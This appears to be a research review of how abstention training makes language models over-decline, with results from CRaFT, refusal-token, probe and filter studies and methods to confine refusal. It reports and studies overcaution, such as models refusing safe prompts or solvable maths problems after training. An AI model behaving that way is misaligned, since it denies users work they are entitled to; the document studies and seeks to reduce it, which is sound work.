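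A model can respond to a prompt's format and instructions as well as its words. For example, models tend to choose "Unknown" on solvable logic problems when that option is offered, a tendency called abstention inflation. In a more extreme case from December 2025, Wang and colleagues' model never declined an unanswerable question unless an instruction permitted it to, although only half of its training prompts had contained such an instruction. They conclude that the model's ability to refuse depends on the instruction, and advise developers to include one in the system prompt.

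This result counts against a general readiness to decline, which should have produced at least a few abstentions without the instruction. It partly supports the surface account, since whether the model abstained at all depended on a sentence in the prompt. But the model may still have been responding to its own accuracy. It may have distinguished the questions it couldn't answer either way, with the instruction affecting only whether it abstained on them. The researchers could have checked by looking for an internal signal that still distinguished those questions without the instruction.

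The training method may also have contributed. If the model never said "I don't know" on the half of the prompts without the instruction, reinforcement learning had no such responses to reward there. In that case, showing the model a few examples of saying "I don't know" without the instruction before reinforcement learning might have prevented the failure.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

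A model can develop a general readiness to say "I don't know" even when researchers label every question by whether the model knows the answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, which introduces a training method called CRaFT, attributes over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

A static conflict arises when a model represents two questions in almost the same way but their labels are opposite. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of Belize's Stann Creek District in six attempts out of ten, and the capital of Cayo District in four out of ten. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label for Stann Creek is "Dangriga" and the label for Cayo is "I don't know". The model's internal states for the two questions may be nearly identical, so training it to decline the Cayo question also makes it more likely to decline the Stann Creek question.

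The size of this effect depends on the mix of labels. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group, and a share $s$ of them have the label "I don't know". If it declines each with probability $q$, the part of the training loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-\,s \log q - (1-s)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = s$. The CRaFT experiments used four "I don't know" examples for every answer. In a group with that mix, the model would learn to decline with probability 0.8. Since the tests took the model's most likely response each time, it would then decline every question in the group, including the fifth of them that it could answer.

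To look for static conflicts, the researchers compared the internal states of Llama models on different questions. They found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had a very close match (a cosine similarity above 0.97) among the questions labelled with answers. They reduced the number of such matches by keeping the answers the model was most certain of and using "I don't know" for the wrong answers it was least certain of. This removes many confident mistakes from the training set, so the model gets less practice at declining the questions where it is most misleading.

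A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training. It may get the capital of Cayo right four times in ten at first and seven times in ten after fine-tuning on other questions, but the question is still labelled as one to decline. To find such questions, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of questions it already knew well, then tested it again. On MMLU, it improved on 69% of the questions it had been weak on. On TriviaQA, it improved on only 12% after a fine-tuning run of similar size. Any improvement counted, however small, so many of these questions probably stayed below the cut-off. Dynamic conflict therefore seems to matter much less for trivia than one would expect from the MMLU figure.

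CRaFT leaves out questions with either conflict. The table compares it with labelling by correctness alone for Llama 3 8B. The model trained on MMLU was also tested on ARC-c, a set of science questions, and the one trained on TriviaQA was also tested on Natural Questions. Each pair of numbers gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The approximate $d'$ assumes that training changed which questions the model declined but not the answers it would have given.

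| Test set | Before training | Labelled by correctness | CRaFT | $d'$, correctness → CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 1.3 → 1.4 |
| ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-abstention, but on MMLU it lost nearly 11 more right answers per 100 questions than labelling by correctness, while avoiding 12 more errors. Discrimination hardly changed on any of the four sets. Removing the conflicts mostly made the model more cautious, which only weakly supports the idea that they were the main cause of over-abstention.

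On Natural Questions, both methods reduced right and wrong answers by about the same proportion. A general readiness to decline would produce this pattern, but lost knowledge would explain it nearly as well. Fine-tuning on TriviaQA answers without any "I don't know" labels also cut right answers on Natural Questions, from 40.3% to 21.0%, so some of the right answers lost under both methods had probably become errors rather than abstentions.

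Models also learn to decline sooner than they learn to answer better. In Wang and colleagues' main training run, the rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply within the first 40 steps, while accuracy barely rose until later. The early fall could come from a general increase in declining, or from the model learning to use information it already had about which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

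### Declining from ignorance and declining for safety

If abstention training makes a model more ready to decline in general, it might also affect safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two behaviors inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each before and after refusal training (six models in total). The researchers wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. For example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of an invented target, and another the number of a real, sensitive target. The other two prompts were controls, which replaced these targets with ones the model could safely help with.

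For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the refused prompts and their controls:

$$d = \text{mean}\left[h(\text{refused prompt}) - h(\text{control})\right],$$

where $h$ is the activity at the end of the prompt. They then compared the directions of the two differences by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the layer where they agreed most, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Adding either direction to a model's activity also made it refuse more of the harmless control prompts, though much more so in Llama than in Gemma.

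The overlap was asymmetrical. A simple classifier trained to separate the safety prompts from their controls also separated the invented targets from the answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the invented targets was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal also became more distinct in the final layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

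If both kinds of refusal share a signal, a general readiness to refuse could spread from one to the other. But the overlap existed before training and was slightly smaller afterwards (0.75, down from 0.79, in Llama). The prompts about invented targets also test whether a model recognises a name, not whether it can judge its own accuracy. The researchers kept only sets that all six models handled as intended, so the analysis excludes every case of over-abstention.

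The more direct evidence comes from the training runs used to prepare the models. These runs used CRaFT's method to teach abstention and the FalseReject dataset to teach safety refusal, either separately, one after the other in either order, or mixed together. The table shows maths accuracy on GSM8K and the share of safe prompts refused on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

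| Training | GSM8K accuracy: Llama / Qwen / Gemma | Safe prompts refused: Llama / Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 62.6 / 47.6 | 26.4 / 35.3 / 82.8 |
| Abstention only | 42.3 / 37.5 / 45.2 | 59.6 / 54.8 / 68.6 |
| Safety only | 50.3 / 71.1 / 50.9 | 12.4 / 20.4 / 79.6 |
| Abstention, then safety | 66.6 / 70.1 / 51.8 | 15.2 / 18.2 / 32.4 |
| Safety, then abstention | 35.3 / 60.2 / 45.3 | 74.8 / 65.8 / 84.2 |
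| Mixed together | 52.3 / 61.6 / 46.3 | 16.0 / 22.4 / 35.8 |

Abstention training alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of safe prompts and raised Qwen's by half. This is good evidence for a general readiness to decline in those two models, because harmless questions that sound dangerous have little to do with obscure facts. Yang and colleagues' earlier check would have missed such an effect, since it used only prompts that could elicit harmful responses. Gemma, however, refused fewer safe prompts after abstention training, though it had refused far more of them to begin with.

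The same training lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen. Son and colleagues didn't separate refusals from errors, so the models may have declined problems they could solve or become worse at solving them. Both models scored slightly higher on MMLU than before, so they had not begun to decline everything.

The order of training made a large difference. Llama solved 35.3% of the maths problems and refused three-quarters of the safe prompts when abstention training came last, but solved 66.6% and refused 15.2% when safety training came last. One likely reason is that FalseReject, which was designed to reduce unnecessary refusals, teaches models to help with harmless requests that look suspicious. Learning this after abstention training may undo a general tendency to decline. Much of the abstention on factual questions remained with safety training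 last, since Llama still declined 30.5% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 17.2% before any of this training.

### Tracing abstention to individual examples

Luo and colleagues approached the question through the training data. They estimated how much each example in an ordinary fine-tuning set affected a model's tendency to abstain, using influence functions. These approximate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training:

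$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $f$ measures how likely the model is to give abstaining responses to 300 target questions, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should make the model abstain more.

Many of the examples with extreme scores were about things nobody could know. One with a high positive score asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give it. One with a strongly negative score asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway.

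The researchers then retrained four small models after changing 2.5% of the examples. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in those examples with abstentions reliably made the models abstain more, and replacing them with answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

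The models learned different things depending on which training questions had the new responses. After the selected examples were rewritten, abstention rose most on questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, which made up most of the 300 targets. It rose much less on matters of opinion and questions with missing details. Rewriting random examples had relatively broader effects across these other types. Models therefore seem to abstain more readily in general when "I don't know" appears on an assortment of questions, and to learn something narrower when it appears consistently on certain types. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed labels also suggests this.

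A model that has learned the narrower lesson may be responding to either the meaning of a question or its wording. Questions with no known answer share a theme, but they may also share phrases such as "how long will it be before". Luo and colleagues found no substantial loss of precision, so the models were not declining answerable questions indiscriminately. But the robot study showed that a model can pass that test by responding to wording alone.

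When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusal, rewriting the selected examples did lead to over-refusal. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on XSTest fell from 0.516 to 0.252 after they rewrote the highest-scoring examples, but only to 0.504 after they rewrote random ones. On another set of harmless prompts, however, the score rose from 0.644 to 0.764. They suggest that their safety targets covered too broad a range of requests, and that a more specific set might avoid the side effect.

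## Confining trained refusal to the tasks where it is wanted

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance on trivia questions without it also refusing to do arithmetic or write jokes. They can change the training data, set the threshold for declining at run time, or have a separate program decide when to decline. Some of these methods only change how readily the model declines, while others make it better at picking out the requests it should decline.

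### Near-identical questions in the training data

Refusals can spread to other kinds of questions even when they are mixed into a large set of ordinary tasks. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added up to 2,000 refusals to Alpaca, the broad set of instructions mentioned earlier, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the result. Every refusal was a response to a question that concerned events after the model's training ended or left the date unclear. The trained model also declined about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. As few as 200 refusals had a noticeable effect.

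Adding one contrast question for every refusal prevented this. A contrast question closely resembles the questions a model should decline, but the model can answer it. For example, a question about who won an election held after the model's training ended might be paired with one about who won an earlier election, with the year given. Because the two are worded almost identically, the model has to use the date, rather than words such as "election", to decide when to decline.

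Contrast questions also stop abstention from spreading to requests where a developer might want it. Refusals of other unsuitable requests, such as those with missing details, rose from about 40% to 50% without contrast questions but did not rise with them. Some of the TriviaQA refusals may also have been justified, because Llama 3 8B got a third of TriviaQA wrong in the CRaFT experiments. Jain and colleagues count every refusal on TriviaQA as a mistake.

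A second experiment used CoCoNot, a dataset by Brahman and colleagues (2024) with about 10,000 refusals and only 1,000 contrast requests. The researchers added these to UltraChat, a set of general conversations. In the table, the share of unsuitable requests that the model declined was calculated from the published F1 scores. The last two rows add special markers, which the next part explains.

| Added to UltraChat | Unsuitable requests declined | Contrast requests declined | $d'$ |
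|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 1% | 2.2 |
| Refusals | 92% | 32% | 1.9 |
| Refusals and contrast requests | 91% | 18% | 2.2 |
| The same, with one refusal marker | 93% | 13% | 2.6 |
| The same, with five refusal markers | 92% | 12% | 2.6 |

Training on refusals alone made the model far more willing to decline requests and slightly worse at telling which ones to decline. Adding contrast requests restored that ability, even at one for every ten refusals. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original model's, but these were multiple-choice tests, which may not reveal refusals.

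### Markers with adjustable thresholds

Jain and colleagues trained the model to begin every response with a special marker, meaning either "refuse" or "respond". The model predicts this marker as it would any other word, so it gives the refusal marker a probability. The developer sets a threshold $T$, and the program inserts the refusal marker when

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{request}) > T.$$

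The model then usually continues with a refusal. If the probability is 0.3, the model declines at $T = 0.1$ and answers at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ requires no further training. The prompt was a cruder switch of this kind for Wang and colleagues' model, which never declined an unanswerable question unless the prompt permitted it.

If each kind of refusal has its own marker, the developer can also set a separate threshold for each. The researchers used five markers, including one for questions with no determinate answer and one for requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinion. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for these two kinds, refusals rose from 86% to 94% for the indeterminate questions and from 85% to 90% for the requests that treat the model as a person. Refusals of contrast requests hardly changed (11.6% to 11.9%). In the model with a single refusal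 marker, lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised refusals of contrast requests from 13% to 23%.

The gain from separate thresholds may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same requests they used to measure the gain. The markers also don't fully control the response. In one test, the model still refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the "respond" marker.

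In principle, a developer could set a low threshold for a missing-knowledge marker in a quiz and switch the marker off for fiction. Jain and colleagues did not test this. CoCoNot labels requests by type, not by whether a particular model knows the answer. Training with a marker did reduce the spread of refusals to TriviaQA when the data contained few refusals, but the benefit shrank as more were added.

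### Training only a few added weights

Another way to limit side effects is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices and only they change during training. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 3 has about 21,500 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the original. Chen and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the original model has a similar aim, but limits changes in the model's behaviour instead of the number of weights.

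Training only a few added weights does not guarantee that what the model learns will suit other tasks. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. They trained it on one of four datasets at a time and tested it on all four. The adapter was right 91% of the time on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, but only 69% of the time on the other datasets. The original model was right 71% of the time when simply asked whether the passage was sufficient.

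Some of this drop may come from a badly placed threshold, as it did in a related experiment. In that experiment, the researchers kept a model's weights fixed and trained a small network to change the model's internal activity. They call this network a "probe", though most probes only read the activity. They gave it three outputs: the two possible answers and "cannot answer".

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results depended heavily on the network's training set. Training the network on MuSiQue made the model decline 70% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag and 91% of those in αNLI, which asks for the more plausible of two explanations. When the network was trained on αNLI instead, the model declined only 8% of the unanswerable questions in HellaSwag.

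A 7-billion-parameter model did better, but after training on MuSiQue it still declined about a quarter of the answerable questions in each of the other two datasets. Luo, He and colleagues then reset its threshold so that it declined a quarter of all questions, the true share of unanswerable ones. This raised its HellaSwag score, which counts both correct answers and correct abstentions, from 68.2% to 74.4%.

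Training on an even mix of αNLI and MuSiQue, without increasing the total number of examples, cut over-abstention on HellaSwag from 27% to 10%, but the score was again 74.4%. More varied training therefore seems to have corrected the threshold without otherwise improving the model's decisions. The original model scored 78.4% when the researchers offered "cannot answer" as an option in the prompt and set the threshold in the same way.

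These experiments concern missing information in a text, so they are only indirect evidence about training on trivia questions. A developer can still confine abstention more simply by attaching an adapter for factual questions and removing it for everything else, but this requires a reliable way to recognise the type of request first.

### Abstention without abstention training

A model can also learn only to answer, while a separate program decides which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, introduced such a method in October 2026. It works as follows:

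1. Reinforcement learning trains the model on factual questions with a two-way reward (right or not right).
2. The trained model answers every question.
3. A separate method estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
4. A program withholds any answer whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

One way to estimate confidence is semantic entropy. The model answers the question ten more times, and another step groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the entropy is

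$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

It is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The other main estimator was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity at the end of an answer as input. The researchers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong.

They compared this approach with abstention training at the same answer rate, so that a method could not gain an advantage just by declining more. Let $E$ be the number of questions the original model gets wrong, $C$ the net number of errors that training corrects, $D$ the number of original errors that the method withholds, and $A$ the number of questions it answers. The error rate among the answers is

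$$\frac{E - C - D}{A}.$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method makes it decline 30, including 24 it had gotten wrong. If its other answers don't change, 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 23%. If training also corrects two of those 16 errors, the rate falls to 20%, even though the choice of which questions to decline is no better.

The table gives error rates averaged over three models and three factual datasets. Each row uses the answer rate of the abstention training method named in that row. TruthRL is Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, in which abstaining earns 0. UCPO is a variant that adjusts the value of abstaining as training proceeds.

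| Abstention training method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. It did worse than TruthRL, mainly because TruthRL had also improved the model's answers. When semantic entropy was used to filter the original model's answers, 84.6% of those it withheld were wrong, almost the same as TruthRL's 84.3%. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline than this filter on a model with no abstention training.

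The new method's advantage over TruthRL varies by model. Across three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, the new method with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. All of that gain came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the new method's average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

An external filter's threshold is easier to adjust than a reward because it can change from one request to the next, while each new reward value requires another training run. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with TruthRL's abstention reward at −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the answer rate varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. The same change had a larger effect in Wei and colleagues' tests with documents.

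In principle, this makes it easy to keep abstention away from maths or fiction, since the model never learns to write "I don't know" and the program can leave those requests alone. But the researchers always trained and tested on the same factual dataset, so there is no evidence about other tasks. Training for accuracy on trivia could also have side effects. The filter withholds whole answers, so it is of little use for a biography with two doubtful claims, and calculating semantic entropy means generating ten extra answers for every question.

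### Reading the state of a frozen model

A probe that only reads a model's internal activity leaves its answers unchanged, so any harm comes from declining too often. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict at every step of a maths solution whether the final answer would be right. Their program stops a solution as soon as the estimated chance of success falls below the value of abstaining.

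Without abstention, the two models tested got 87% and 88% right on GSM8K, but only 16% and 43% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly weaker, but the transferred probes still beat every other method tested, including adapters trained to abstain.

Davidov and colleagues suggest that their probes capture general signs of eventual success. That is plausible within maths, where the two datasets differ greatly in difficulty. They did not test the probes on trivia, and a probe trained on trivia might not detect that a derivation is failing.

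Even a probe trained on the right task makes mistakes. When the program declined 10% of GSM8K problems, accuracy on the rest rose to 92%. The model that originally solved 88% would therefore have solved about half of the declined problems, so declining them gains almost nothing at a penalty of 1. The probe was more useful on hard problems. When the program declined 90% of OlympiadBench, the weaker model got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that made one decision at a fixed point.

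Luo, He and colleagues used an even simpler probe for missing information. They averaged the model's internal activity $h$ over questions whose passages were sufficient, subtracted the average for those whose passages were not, and scored each new question by how far its activity pointed in that direction:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{sufficient}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{insufficient}}), \qquad s = d \cdot h.$$

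The probe's judgements were right 82.5% of the time on the dataset that supplied the averages and 80.2% on the others, where the adapter had fallen to 69%. However, the comparison favours the probe, because the researchers set its threshold at the median score for each new dataset, which works because exactly half the questions were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable, the probe would decline at least 47% of the answerable ones under the same rule.

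The reason for abstaining also matters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six models and six datasets. It measured how often a probe could tell which of two questions was unanswerable, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information and tested on another were right 77% to 97% of the time. For two sets of passages with missing answers, the range was 77% to 90%.

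Probes trained on one reason for abstaining did not transfer reliably to another. Probes trained on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer, scored 46% to 57% on faulty maths problems. But a classifier using only word frequencies scored 94% on SelfAware, so the probes may have learned the dataset's wording. When the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that the words could predict, transfer to the maths problems rose above 65% in three of the six models. It is therefore unclear whether the models represent the two reasons differently or the datasets' wording obscured what the reasons have in common.

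A good probe also doesn't guarantee a better system. Kamiński and colleagues found that, on single questions, using a probe to decide when to abstain worked better than no control but worse than a one-line prompt telling the model when to abstain.

### Declining a topic and its subtypes

A developer could also try to confine refusals by subject. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that tests how precisely models can do this. It contains 394 harmless concepts, arranged from general to specific, and 156 combinations of them. A model that has to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

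SELECT measures how well different methods keep a refusal within its intended subject. It can't show whether a model recognises its own ignorance, because the model may know a great deal about the forbidden topics, such as rivers.

Most techniques led models to decline more than 80% of questions about the chosen concept. The rate was 19 percentage points lower on average for questions about the concept's subtypes and particular examples. The table shows averages across the four open models. For $d'$, declining a question about a subtype counts as a hit, and declining one about a broader or neighbouring concept counts as a false alarm.

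| Technique | Chosen concept declined | Subtypes declined | Broader and neighbouring concepts answered | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 78% | 54% | 79% | 0.9 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Changing internal activity (steering) | 87% | 61% | 86% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 63% | 46% | 85% | 0.9 |

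Fine-tuning extended refusals to subtypes most reliably, but it also led the model to decline almost a third of the questions about concepts it should have left alone. Steering caused fewer of these unwanted refusals but missed more subtypes. Measured by $d'$, the two methods separated subtypes from other concepts about equally well, and fine-tuning produced more refusals overall. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off for single concepts, because its rates for declining subtypes and answering other questions are closest together. That gap is a poor measure of the trade-off, since a model that declined half of all questions at random would have no gap.

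The training data also helped the fine-tuned models with the subtypes, since it included 20 questions about them for each concept. The models did much worse on combinations such as damage to rivers from nylon production, where they answered only 48% of the related questions they should have answered.

### Threshold or discrimination

Refusal markers, external filters and explicit instructions let a developer adjust the refusal threshold at run time. Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of request can improve results overall if the system recognises each kind correctly. More varied training data can also improve the threshold, as the mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue did.

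A model needs better information about which requests to decline if it is to separate them more accurately from those it should answer. In the CoCoNot experiment, contrast questions provided this information, and training with markers helped further. Better confidence estimates also helped on trivia. At the same answer rate, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld using the model's average word probabilities. Adapters helped on the kind of data they were trained on, but much of the benefit disappeared on other data.

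If a model trained to say "I don't know" to trivia questions starts declining maths problems, lowering its confidence threshold for maths would recover some correct answers but also bring back some wrong ones. To separate the problems the model can solve from those it can't, a developer would need training examples from maths or a probe trained on maths problems.
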